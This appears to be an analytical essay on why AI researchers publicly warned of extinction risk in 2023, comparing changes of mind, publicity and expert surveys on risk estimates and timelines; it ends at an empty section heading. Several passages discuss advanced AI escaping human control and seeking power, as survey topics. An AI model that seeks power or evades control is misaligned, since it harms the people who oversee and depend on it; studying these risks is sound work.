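| Geoffrey Hinton | Smarter machines would be hard to control, but were decades away; nuclear war and viruses were bigger threats | Smarter-than-human AI in perhaps 5 to 20 years; extinction a serious possibility | Timing and attention; willingness to speak after leaving Google; probability probably rose | PaLM and GPT-4; digital copies can share what they learn |
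| Yoshua Bengio | Existential risk was "science fiction"; human-level AI was decades to centuries away | Human-level AI in 5 to 20 years; catastrophe a real possibility | Timing, attention and very probably probability | ChatGPT, then GPT-4's progress in reasoning |
| Douglas Hofstadter | GPT-3 was hollow, but AI's progress already frightened him in 2014 | AI is "terrifying" | Probably timing and attention; no figures | No reason in the remarks quoted above |
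| Yann LeCun | Machines would not want power, and engineers could train them to behave | The same | Perhaps timing, by Bengio's account | Intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate |

### How far to trust the accounts

People who describe a change of mind may remember it as more dramatic than it was, and journalists have reason to exaggerate it further. TIME reported that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, but he wrote in his own essay that he first looked for mistakes and that his concern grew gradually over the winter and spring. When the BBC ran a headline in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work, he objected that he had never said so to anyone. Coverage of Hinton has been similar. In a book excerpt that Fortune (2026) published, Robert Wright contrasts the ebullient researcher he interviewed in 1983 with the somber Hinton of today. The contrast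 is fair, but it leaves out 2015, when Hinton was pessimistic about AI and kept working on it.

Kuran warned that people exaggerate how early they came round to the winning side, but Hinton and Bengio both say they were late, and Bengio calls himself short-sighted. Admitting a mistake can also be flattering, since scientists admire people who change their minds in the face of evidence, but Ford's interviews confirm that both men really held their earlier views. Bengio's long interest in the subject does not necessarily mean that he had been hiding a worry about it. He wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, but the next sentence of the FAQ is about discrimination and the concentration of power.

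Of the four, Bengio is the strongest case for this explanation. He dismissed the risk in print in 2018, was partway through changing his view in April 2023, and had largely completed the change by August. He attributed each step to what a particular system could do. The first explanation predicts that people who spoke up in 2023 had been worried earlier, which is wrong about Bengio. There is also good evidence that Hinton changed his view of the timing. But he had seen years before that his creation could be dangerous, so the popular story that he suddenly realized it is wrong. The evidence about Hofstadter is too limited to count for much either way.

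The publicly known cases of experts changing their minds are also a skewed sample. Reporters seek out experts who have become worried, while someone who was frightened in 2017 but had relaxed by 2023 would have had little reason to say so and would have received no coverage for it. Lists of worried experts also often include people who had been worried all along. Matuschak's list includes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks superintelligent AI is the most likely reason he will die, and nothing there suggests that GPT-4 led him to that view. Stuart Russell had written a book about the danger four years before he signed the extinction statement.

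Not all the dramatic cases since then involve a change of mind. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to 凤凰网, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words carefully for the press but expressed fear in private. If he is right, some people at these companies still hide their concern, as the first explanation describes, while others changed their minds because of language models.

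One way to avoid the selection problem is to choose people before knowing whether they will change their minds. The Turing Award committee chose its three winners for their work on neural networks, years before the 2023 letters, and two of them changed their minds. That is a high proportion, but the group is very small, and all three knew the technology far better than most researchers do. Asking all 23 people on Ford's list the same questions again would be a better test. The anonymous surveys found a shift in expected AI timelines across the profession similar to Hinton's, but no rise in the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

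## The view that the wave reflected publicity more than expert opinion

If the median researcher gave the same estimate of the risk before and after the warnings of 2023, expert opinion may have changed little. On the skeptical reading, a minority of the field was worried, much as it had been for years. After ChatGPT made AI front-page news, reporters looked for people who would say something dramatic about it, and some of those people ran companies that stood to gain from the attention. The public then mistook the views of a vocal minority for a change of opinion across the profession.

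This reading is consistent with Bengio really having changed his mind, because he is one researcher among many thousands. It is also consistent with the first explanation's claim that most researchers' beliefs about the danger hardly moved. The two explanations differ on how many of the researchers who stayed silent were also worried, which would be many if the letters revealed hidden concern but few if they were mostly publicity.

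A warning can reach far more people while its content stays much the same. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg 2026) compares posts by people who had resigned from AI companies over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Jacob Coxon's post that September passed 100 million within days, though Lichtenberg calls it nearly identical to Leike's. He attributes the difference largely to timing, since the American public had by then turned against data centers. He also cites Kuran's work with Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so 100 million views are no evidence of how many experts agree. Lichtenberg thinks Hinton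 had no such help in May 2023, but the excitement over ChatGPT probably helped draw attention to his warning.

### Why people signed the March letter

Most attention to the March letter went to a few famous signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked other signatories why they had signed. The two MIT students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory at MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions, some through online forms, and spoke with 21 people. The group spanned five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

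Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, research director at an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but signed because he could see that its main signatories would give it public impact. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected a pause, but thought the letter was the only way to get so much attention from the press and regulators.

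Their own worries were mostly about the present or near future: convincing falsehoods, scams that use cloned voices, people growing attached to chatbots, and a few companies becoming as powerful as states. Most mentioned job losses. A few worried mainly about extinction. James Koppel, who founded a business that trains software engineers, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

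So it was a mistake to count every signature on the March letter as a vote for the view that AI might end humanity, though it is harder to say how big a mistake. About a quarter of the people the students emailed responded, and signatories with reservations about the letter may have been especially keen to explain them. Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample is very small and biased. It is enough to show that some signatories were like Vardi and Baeza-Yates, but not to estimate what share of the thousands who signed were.

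The signatories who were interviewed were still worried, and every one of them thought that companies were developing AI too fast. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge wouldn't just build one and let the public try it. Alessandro Saffiotti of Örebro University in Sweden said that people were building systems too complex to understand and control, and called this "an extremely dangerous situation". Nearly all of the interviewees traced their fears to the fact that nobody knows how large models arrive at their answers, and the argument about loss of control starts from the same fact. Someone who worries about misinformation for this reason is therefore closer to Hinton's position than the contrast between present harms and extinction suggests.

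The students' findings also apply only to the March letter. The May statement is a single sentence that mentions extinction, so nobody could sign it while disagreeing with most of it. At least six of the people the students interviewed signed it too, according to the Center for AI Safety's list: Barto, Saffiotti, Vardi, Phillip Isola, Steve Petersen and Benjamin Rosman. In late April, Vardi had told Struckman that "Doomsday is not upon us." He would not say whether it was coming, only that people had to deal with present dangers now. His two signatures are consistent with that, since a person can think extinction likely enough to be a global priority and still spend more time worrying about present dangers such as phishing emails.

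### The charge of self-serving hype

Some critics thought the warnings were harmful as well as exaggerated. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called the May statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker argued that talk of hypothetical extinction distracts the public and regulators from harms that AI companies already cause, such as exploiting workers, using stolen data and consuming enough energy to worsen climate change.

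Other critics explained what the companies might gain. The technology columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in Altman's position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), because it implies that the product is very powerful, and customers pay for power. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!", a bluff that makes a fighter look dangerous without having to fight. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected that the campaign was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had once asked for regulation too, and companies that do so often get a say in the rules.

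Critics saw competitive interests behind the March letter. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* points out that a ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would mainly have held back OpenAI while its rivals, some of whose staff had signed the letter, caught up. The obvious example is Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. By July he had launched his own AI company.

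Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell also objected to the March letter, which cites "Stochastic Parrots", their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Part of their complaint was about who is responsible for the harms. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes them to "the acts of people and corporations" that deploy automated systems, while warnings about powerful digital minds can make it sound as though the software is to blame.

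The philosopher Émile Torres blamed an ideology, longtermism, more than a sales strategy. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres said that longtermists had promoted human-level AI as something that would save humanity. According to Torres, billionaires believed them, companies started building it, and the same people were now "freaking out" at the speed of progress. If Torres is right, these people helped to cause the problem, but their alarm is genuine. Even Rushkoff told Popular Science that most of the signatories of the May statement meant well.

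The critics are right that some signatories had something to gain, but a motive for saying something is not evidence that the speaker doesn't believe it. Altman would have had the same commercial reason to sound alarmed whether he was frightened or not. Critics could also make this charge against almost any public statement about AI, because almost any statement will be good for some company. They saw the interests of OpenAI's rivals behind the March letter, which would have hurt OpenAI, and OpenAI's own interests behind the May statement, which might have helped it.

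Many people with nothing to sell also signed, which is a better test of whether the warnings were made for publicity. The Center for AI Safety's list includes Barto, who had retired from the University of Massachusetts, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, the climate writer Bill McKibben and many professors of computer science. Hinton had just left Google. But a few of the professors also worked for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and staff of the leading labs make up a sizable part of the list. Academics can also benefit from attention, whether they support the warnings or criticize them. Some of the people who dismissed the risk of extinction had more obvious interests, including LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist.

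The hype charge may well explain why some executives signed, and it helps explain why the press listened to them, but it does much less to explain why retired professors signed. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers themselves wrote that they were dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed the March letter, in a passage in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023).

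Baker's point about distraction doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and Hendrycks answered it separately. Popular Science quotes Hendrycks as saying that it would be reckless to focus only on present harms and also reckless to ignore them. He and Baker disagree about what governments should do first, and someone could side with Baker and still think the chance of extinction was 5%.

### Counting signatures

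Another argument for the skeptical reading is that very few researchers signed the May statement. Grace and colleagues sent the 2023 survey to more than 20,000 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. About 350 people had signed the statement on the day it appeared, less than 2% of that number, and many of them were executives or worked in other fields.

The comparison proves little, because researchers who did not sign may still have agreed with the statement. Some had not heard of it before it came out, and others may have had employers who would have disliked it or may have avoided signing statements in general. Altman, Hassabis and Hinton did not sign the March letter but did sign the May statement, so a count of signatures in April would have classed all three as unconcerned.

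The survey shows how misleading such a count can be. In October 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. That is about 1,000 people, nearly three times the number who had signed by the first day, so most of them could not have been among those early signatories. Grace and colleagues concluded that concern about existential risk is widespread among AI researchers. This seriously undermines the claim that the signatories were an isolated minority, but it is consistent with the claim that concern in the field did not rise.

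Larger petitions don't measure expert opinion any better. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter against what it called "A.I. doom", whose signatories strongly rejected the predictions of Musk and Altman (Fortune, 2023). It had more than 1,370 signatures, about four times as many as the May statement had on its first day. Counting signatures would therefore suggest that experts had turned against the idea that AI could cause extinction within two months of that statement. Because anyone could sign the March letter, it has more than 31,000 signatures, which is more than the number of researchers AI Impacts contacted.

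Researchers who stayed silent did not necessarily agree with the May statement, and some prominent researchers who did not sign it explained why. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected scientists who had signed it but that he did not understand how AI could cause extinction.

The Center for AI Safety wrote in 2025 that its statement was meant "to establish a consensus about risks from AI". The center was not trying to measure opinion, so it collected the names of people who agreed and not of those who didn't. Its 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, but no survey of AI researchers.

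### Whether researchers think the concern is informed

AI Impacts asked researchers how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstanding the research. In 2023, 55% of the 671 respondents to this question chose one of the two strongest answers, compared with 59% in 2022.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 11% | 11% |
| To a large extent | 48% | 44% |
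| Somewhat | 25% | 29% |
| Not much | 14% | 15% |
| Hardly at all | 3% | 2% |

This is some of the best evidence for the skeptical reading. Between the two surveys, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others had publicly endorsed the concern. If their example had persuaded other researchers that the concern was well informed, far fewer should have attributed it to misunderstanding. The share who did fell by only four points. With 671 answers, the margin of error for the 2023 figure alone is nearly that large, so there may have been no real change.

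The question's wording weakens this evidence, though. "People" could mean Hinton and Bengio, but it could also mean a respondent's relatives. Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands AI. The risks could be anything from unemployment to extinction. A researcher who thinks most people got their idea of AI from films could answer "to a large extent" and still put the risk of extinction at 10%. This question is ambiguous even if the rest of the survey is sound.

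The same answers can also support the first explanation. A worried researcher who knew that most colleagues blamed such worries on ignorance would have had good reason to keep quiet, especially early in a career. It would help to know how many colleagues the respondents thought were worried, and why. If respondents knew that many colleagues were worried but thought them confused, the signatories were speaking for a good part of the field without having convinced the rest.

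## What anonymous surveys of researchers found

AI researchers' anonymous estimates of the risk did not rise between 2022 and 2023, and on one question they fell. Their timelines changed much more. Respondents in October 2023 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to arrive 13 years sooner than respondents in the summer of 2022 had. Support for safety research grew, but almost entirely before ChatGPT's release.

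Most of this evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In 2016 and 2022 the survey team wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Almost all the questions were identical in the two years, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. They offered each researcher $50 for about 15 minutes' work and described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

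ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that each round uses the same questions with a new sample of researchers. The results can show that the field's answers changed, but not which researchers changed their minds.

In late 2019, between the first two rounds, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors from the same two conferences, with many questions worded differently. It also went back to the people who had answered in 2016, so part of the study is a panel, a survey that questions the same people again.

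An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), questioned experts in 2012 and 2013, including a group called the TOP100. The respondents were not a sample of NeurIPS and ICML authors, so the results can't serve as an earlier point in the same series as the later surveys.

| Survey | Whom they invited | Responses (rate) | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Want more priority for safety research |
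|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 (over 15%) | 5% | 2061 | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | All authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML | 524 (20%) | 2% | 2060, for an easier milestone | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of 2021 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | 5% | 2060 | 68% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 2047 | 70% |

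Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so the number of answers to a particular question is often far below the total.

### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

Everyone who takes ESPAI answers the question about long-run outcomes, which range from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median for the worst outcome was the same in 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues report that other measures of the same answers went down:

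| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share of respondents giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

If both groups were random samples of the field, a ten-point drop in the last row would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, so the groups' answers really did differ. Researchers also gave slightly less probability to extremely good outcomes. Their answers had moved toward the middle, so it would be too simple to say that they had become less worried.

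The 2022 column is the best single piece of evidence that researchers were already concerned before they said so in public. Several months before ChatGPT came out, nearly half of the respondents privately gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, in a survey whose invitation had not mentioned risk. If the letters and the new chatbots had alarmed the field as a whole, that share should have risen in 2023, but the 2023 column shows no increase.

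The 2% median from 2019, lower than those before and after it, may come from a change in the question. Most of the 2019 respondents considered machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, rather than machines that beat people at every task. That is a lower bar, and a researcher could reasonably think that machines which only just clear it are less dangerous. Zhang and colleagues regarded the answers about long-run impact as consistent with those from 2016. Even if the 2% is right, the successive medians of 5%, 2%, 5% and 5% do not show a rising trend.

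### Direct questions about extinction

The phrase "extremely bad" in the question about outcomes is vague, so from 2022 ESPAI respondents also answered one of several direct questions, assigned at random. Each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the questions differed in the cause or period they specified. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods published in October 2025, gives their wording.

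| What respondents estimated | Median 2022 (answers) | Median 2023 (answers) | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% (162) | 10% (661) | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 5% (655) | 41% |

The medians did not change, and the mean for the first question changed little. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with an audience at Harvard, puts the 2023 survey's mean at 16.2%, and the 2022 mean was about the same. The answers vary widely, with many respondents saying 1% or less and a minority giving numbers high enough to pull the mean up to three times the median.

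Answers to the direct questions and to the question about outcomes give different results on whether the risk estimates fell. Only 149 people answered the first direct question in 2022, so a change of a few points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. But none of the four versions supports the idea that estimates rose.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability in the second row can't be higher than the one in the first, yet the median was twice as high in both years. Different people answered the two questions, and perhaps the mention of losing control brought a specific danger to mind. In any case, the 5% is a rough figure.

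On the direct questions, the median answer in 2023 was 10% among researchers who took their undergraduate degrees in Asia and 5% among those who took them in Europe or North America. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it.

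Senior researchers as a group were no more worried than their younger colleagues in 2023, though the fame of Hinton and Bengio could give the impression that they were. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share was 59% among those with over 1,000 citations, 56% among those with over 10,000, and 48% among those who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

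Grace and colleagues also asked in 2023 how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. Respondents were most concerned about false information such as deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% each for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. These answers resemble what the signatories of the March letter told Struckman and Kupiec.

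### Why AI might be dangerous

ESPAI includes questions about some of the steps in the case for extinction-level risk. One step is that AI systems might speed up AI research itself. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

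Two related medians barely changed, even compared with 2016. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. The median chance of this happening within 30 years of HLMI was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later rounds.

Another step is that advanced AI might seek power. In 2023 respondents estimated the chance that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median estimate below 50%. The question was new, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The answers suggest that many researchers shared some of LeCun's doubts on this point, although most respondents still gave a bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

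Researchers changed their minds about when HLMI would arrive much more than about what would happen afterwards. These answers fit the view that the new language models were mainly evidence about what machines can do.

### When researchers expected human-level AI

The HLMI date that appears in headlines is a calculation, and no respondent need have given it. Half of the respondents say in how many years they think there will be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points, and the survey team fits a smooth curve to them. The curve for respondent i, Fᵢ(t), gives that person's probability that HLMI will be feasible by year t. The team then averages the curves of all N respondents:

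F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The published forecast is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgment. If half the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive in 2030 and the other half were certain of 2100, the average curve would reach 50% in 2030 and stay there for 70 years. One more person on either side could change the forecast by decades. Real answers are spread more evenly, but the method still affects the result. When Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers differently, they got 2058 instead of 2061. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 forecast as 2059, and later changes to its code and data cleaning made it 2060.

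A difference of one to three years between surveys is therefore too small to mean much. The forecast moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but by 13 years in the 2023 survey, to 2047. HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

Grace and colleagues give good reasons to think that this shift was real. The wider range of venues in 2023 can't explain it, because researchers from the original two conferences gave almost the same date as everyone else. The question format can't explain it either. People who estimate probabilities for fixed years always give later dates than people who estimate years for fixed probabilities. In 2023 the first group put HLMI 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away, but even 34 years was less than the combined forecast of 37 years from the 2022 survey.

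Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later. The average change was one year. The date for a 50% chance that machines could do every human occupation moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, but was still about 70 years later than the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so this gap makes little sense and is a reason not to take either date literally.

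The forecast for all tasks together moved by 13 years, while the forecast for the typical task moved by one. One possible reason is that researchers concluded from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that a single approach could handle many kinds of work. Bengio reached a similar conclusion when he decided that neural networks might not be missing an essential ingredient after all. But respondents did not explain their answers, so this is a guess.

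The timing of these results fits the second explanation for the events of 2023 well. The forecast hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The evidence from the earliest dates is less clear. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. So respondents in 2023 thought HLMI within a few years was a little more likely than those in 2022 had, but they were still more cautious about the very near future than those in 2016.

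### The same researchers in 2016 and 2019

Zhang and colleagues' study included a panel that tracked some individual forecasts before the recent language models came out. They wrote to all 352 people who had taken the 2016 survey and received 84 responses. For 49 of these, they could compare the person's new answer with their earlier answer to exactly the same question about HLMI.

If anything, these 49 people had come to expect HLMI later. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of it moved from 2062 to 2076 in little more than three years. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, so it might be noise. The researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave almost the same date as the full 2016 sample (2060 compared with 2058), though for the easier milestone.

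In 2016, researchers thought AI would have a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019, they said 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language processing may explain the change. But this progress did not make researchers expect human-level AI any sooner. Until at least 2019, many seem to have regarded better text generation as a narrow achievement, as Hinton and Bengio mostly did.

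The panel covers only forecasts of when HLMI would arrive, all made before ChatGPT, and 49 people are too few to support firm conclusions. But their answers don't suggest that researchers were steadily coming to expect HLMI sooner in the years before the public warnings. If the people who spoke up in 2023 had been growing more alarmed about timing since 2016, they were unusual.

### Support for safety research

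Researchers' views on safety research changed before their timelines did. ESPAI defines AI safety research as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Asked how much society should prioritize this research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", 49% of respondents in 2016 said more or much more, as did 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

The increase between 2016 and 2022 is much too large to be sampling error, even though only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The two-point increase after that is well within the margin of error. So about nine-tenths of the growth, and perhaps all of it, came before ChatGPT.

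The question's wording may even understate the change, because respondents compare the priority they want for safety research with its current priority. As the field grew, someone who wanted a fixed amount of safety research should have become less likely to ask for more, but more people asked for it.

Respondents could support more safety research without fearing extinction. A researcher who worried only about unreliable software could well have answered "much more". The examples of safety research that respondents saw included research on long-term existential risks, but also policy research on spreading the benefits of AI and work to make AI's decisions easier to understand. In 2023 half of the respondents saw an additional example about bias, which made no difference to their answers.

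ESPAI respondents also rated a problem closer to the fears behind the May statement. They first read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents rated this problem more important and harder in 2022 than in 2016. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

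Researchers had also become less hopeful. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both 2022 and 2023. It was still 20% in the 2019 survey, so if the surveys' different definitions of HLMI did not matter much, the fall came between late 2019 and the summer of 2022.

None of the three explanations fits this pattern very well. Researchers' private opinion of safety research had changed a lot, so the field had not simply held the same views all along. That change came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused it, although earlier language models might have. When people warned about AI in 2023, two-thirds of the profession already wanted safety research to have more priority. The first explanation comes closest, because much of the support existed by the summer of 2022, months before the public statements, but some of it was fairly new.

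### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of ESPAI in 2024 and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, still relied on the 2023 survey for the date of HLMI. The 2024 results would show whether the jump in timelines continued and whether the fall in the share of respondents giving at least 10% lasted.

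The same review describes a newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's median expert expects AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". Because the panel surveys the same experts repeatedly, it can eventually show how individuals change their minds. But its first results date from 2025, too late to record what those experts believed before ChatGPT.

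Some evidence suggests that researchers have since become more willing to slow AI down. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In the nearest ESPAI question, from 2023, respondents chose the rate of progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. A slower rate was chosen by 35%, the current rate by 27% and a faster one by 39%.

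A rise from about a third to over half would be large, but the two questions are too different for the answers to show how much opinion changed. The 2023 question did not offer stopping as an option. Wanting a slowdown is also a view about policy, which can change even if researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction do not. Unease already extended well beyond a small group of safety campaigners by the summer of 2022, although Sandle's article presents the result as a sign that it is no longer confined to them.

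## Whether a flat median means unchanged belief

ESPAI's median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome shows only the middle answer in each round. Other researchers could have become much more worried without changing the median, and someone who answered 5% twice could still have come to expect the danger years sooner. Each round also reached different people, and some researchers refused to take part because they disliked the questions.

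### What a median can hide

Suppose 100 researchers estimate the risk. Forty say 1%, twenty say 5% and forty say 10%, so the median is 5% and the mean is 5.4%. If the forty who said 10% all raise their estimates to 30%, the mean rises to 13.4%, but the median stays at 5% because the researchers in the middle haven't changed their estimates.

A sharp rise in alarm among a large minority could have left ESPAI's median unchanged. But the means suggest that no such rise happened between 2022 and 2023. The mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the mean for the direct question about extinction stayed at about 16%.

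Beliefs seem to have shifted before 2023 without changing the median. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), published two weeks before the March letter, compares the full spread of answers in 2016 and 2022. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. If six in every hundred researchers move from 5% to 50%, the mean rises by 2.7 points and the median doesn't change.

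The 2022 team wrote to about 4,300 researchers, a random half of the authors at two conferences. If the respondents were typical, nine percent of those conferences' authors, or nearly 800 people, already thought months before ChatGPT came out that HLMI would be at least as likely as not to end in catastrophe. Many very worried researchers could therefore have spoken up in 2023 without changing their minds. But this group had grown since 2016, so some of their concern was fairly recent.

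Medians also tend to stay at round numbers, because people usually estimate probabilities as 5% or 10% and seldom as 7%. The three medians are identical partly by luck. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two or three more in every hundred had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10%, and the surveys would have seemed to show concern halving after ChatGPT.

### The same 5%, but sooner

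ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes assumes that HLMI will exist at some point but gives no date, so a researcher can come to expect HLMI decades sooner without changing their answer.

The chance of a catastrophe by a particular date also depends on how likely HLMI is to arrive by then:

risk by year T = P(HLMI by year T) × P(extremely bad outcome, given HLMI)

This is a simplification, because it assumes that the catastrophe would follow soon after HLMI and that nothing short of HLMI could cause it. If a researcher who puts the second number at 5% raises their estimate of the chance of HLMI by some date from 35% to 50%, the risk by that date rises from 1.75% to 2.5%, an increase of more than two-fifths. Their answer to ESPAI is still 5%.

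The direct questions about extinction don't assume that HLMI will exist, so the answers can reflect a change of mind about whether it ever will. That change would have to be very large to show up. Someone who raised their probability of HLMI ever existing from 80% to 95%, and still put the risk at 5% if it did, would raise their overall estimate only from 4% to 4.75%. The only version with a deadline covers the next 100 years, and the survey team first used it in 2023. ESPAI therefore has no before-and-after figures for the risk over the next 20 or 30 years, the period Hinton and Bengio were talking about.

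Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI 13 years earlier than those in 2022 did, so their answers together imply a higher risk by mid-century, unless their estimate of the danger itself fell. The median estimate didn't fall, but the mean on the question about outcomes did, so it isn't clear whether, or by how much, the average researcher's estimate of near-term risk rose.

It is a little surprising that the median stayed at 5%. If HLMI comes sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control it, so one might expect them to think it more dangerous. Perhaps many didn't think the extra years mattered much. Others may have found language models reassuring, since a system that learns from human writing might better understand what people want. Respondents did not give reasons, so nobody can tell whether either explanation is right.

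### Different people each time

In a repeated cross-section, the median can also stay flat while individual researchers change their minds, if the field's membership changes too. For example, if 100 researchers all raise their estimate from 5% to 10% while 150 newcomers join with an estimate of 5%, the median is still 5%.

AI research has grown fast enough for changes in who answers the surveys to matter. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey had worked in their main area of AI for five years, so many of the people who answered in 2023 were probably not yet publishing in 2016. The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable, because much less of the field can turn over in 14 months.

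The wider range of venues in 2023 seems to have made little difference to the results. The 58% of participants who had published at one of the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

Where respondents come from matters more. Those who took their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. If the share of such researchers changed between rounds, the overall figures could shift without anyone changing their mind. In 2023, people in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, so a representative sample would probably have produced slightly earlier dates and slightly higher risk estimates.

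### Who refused and who answered

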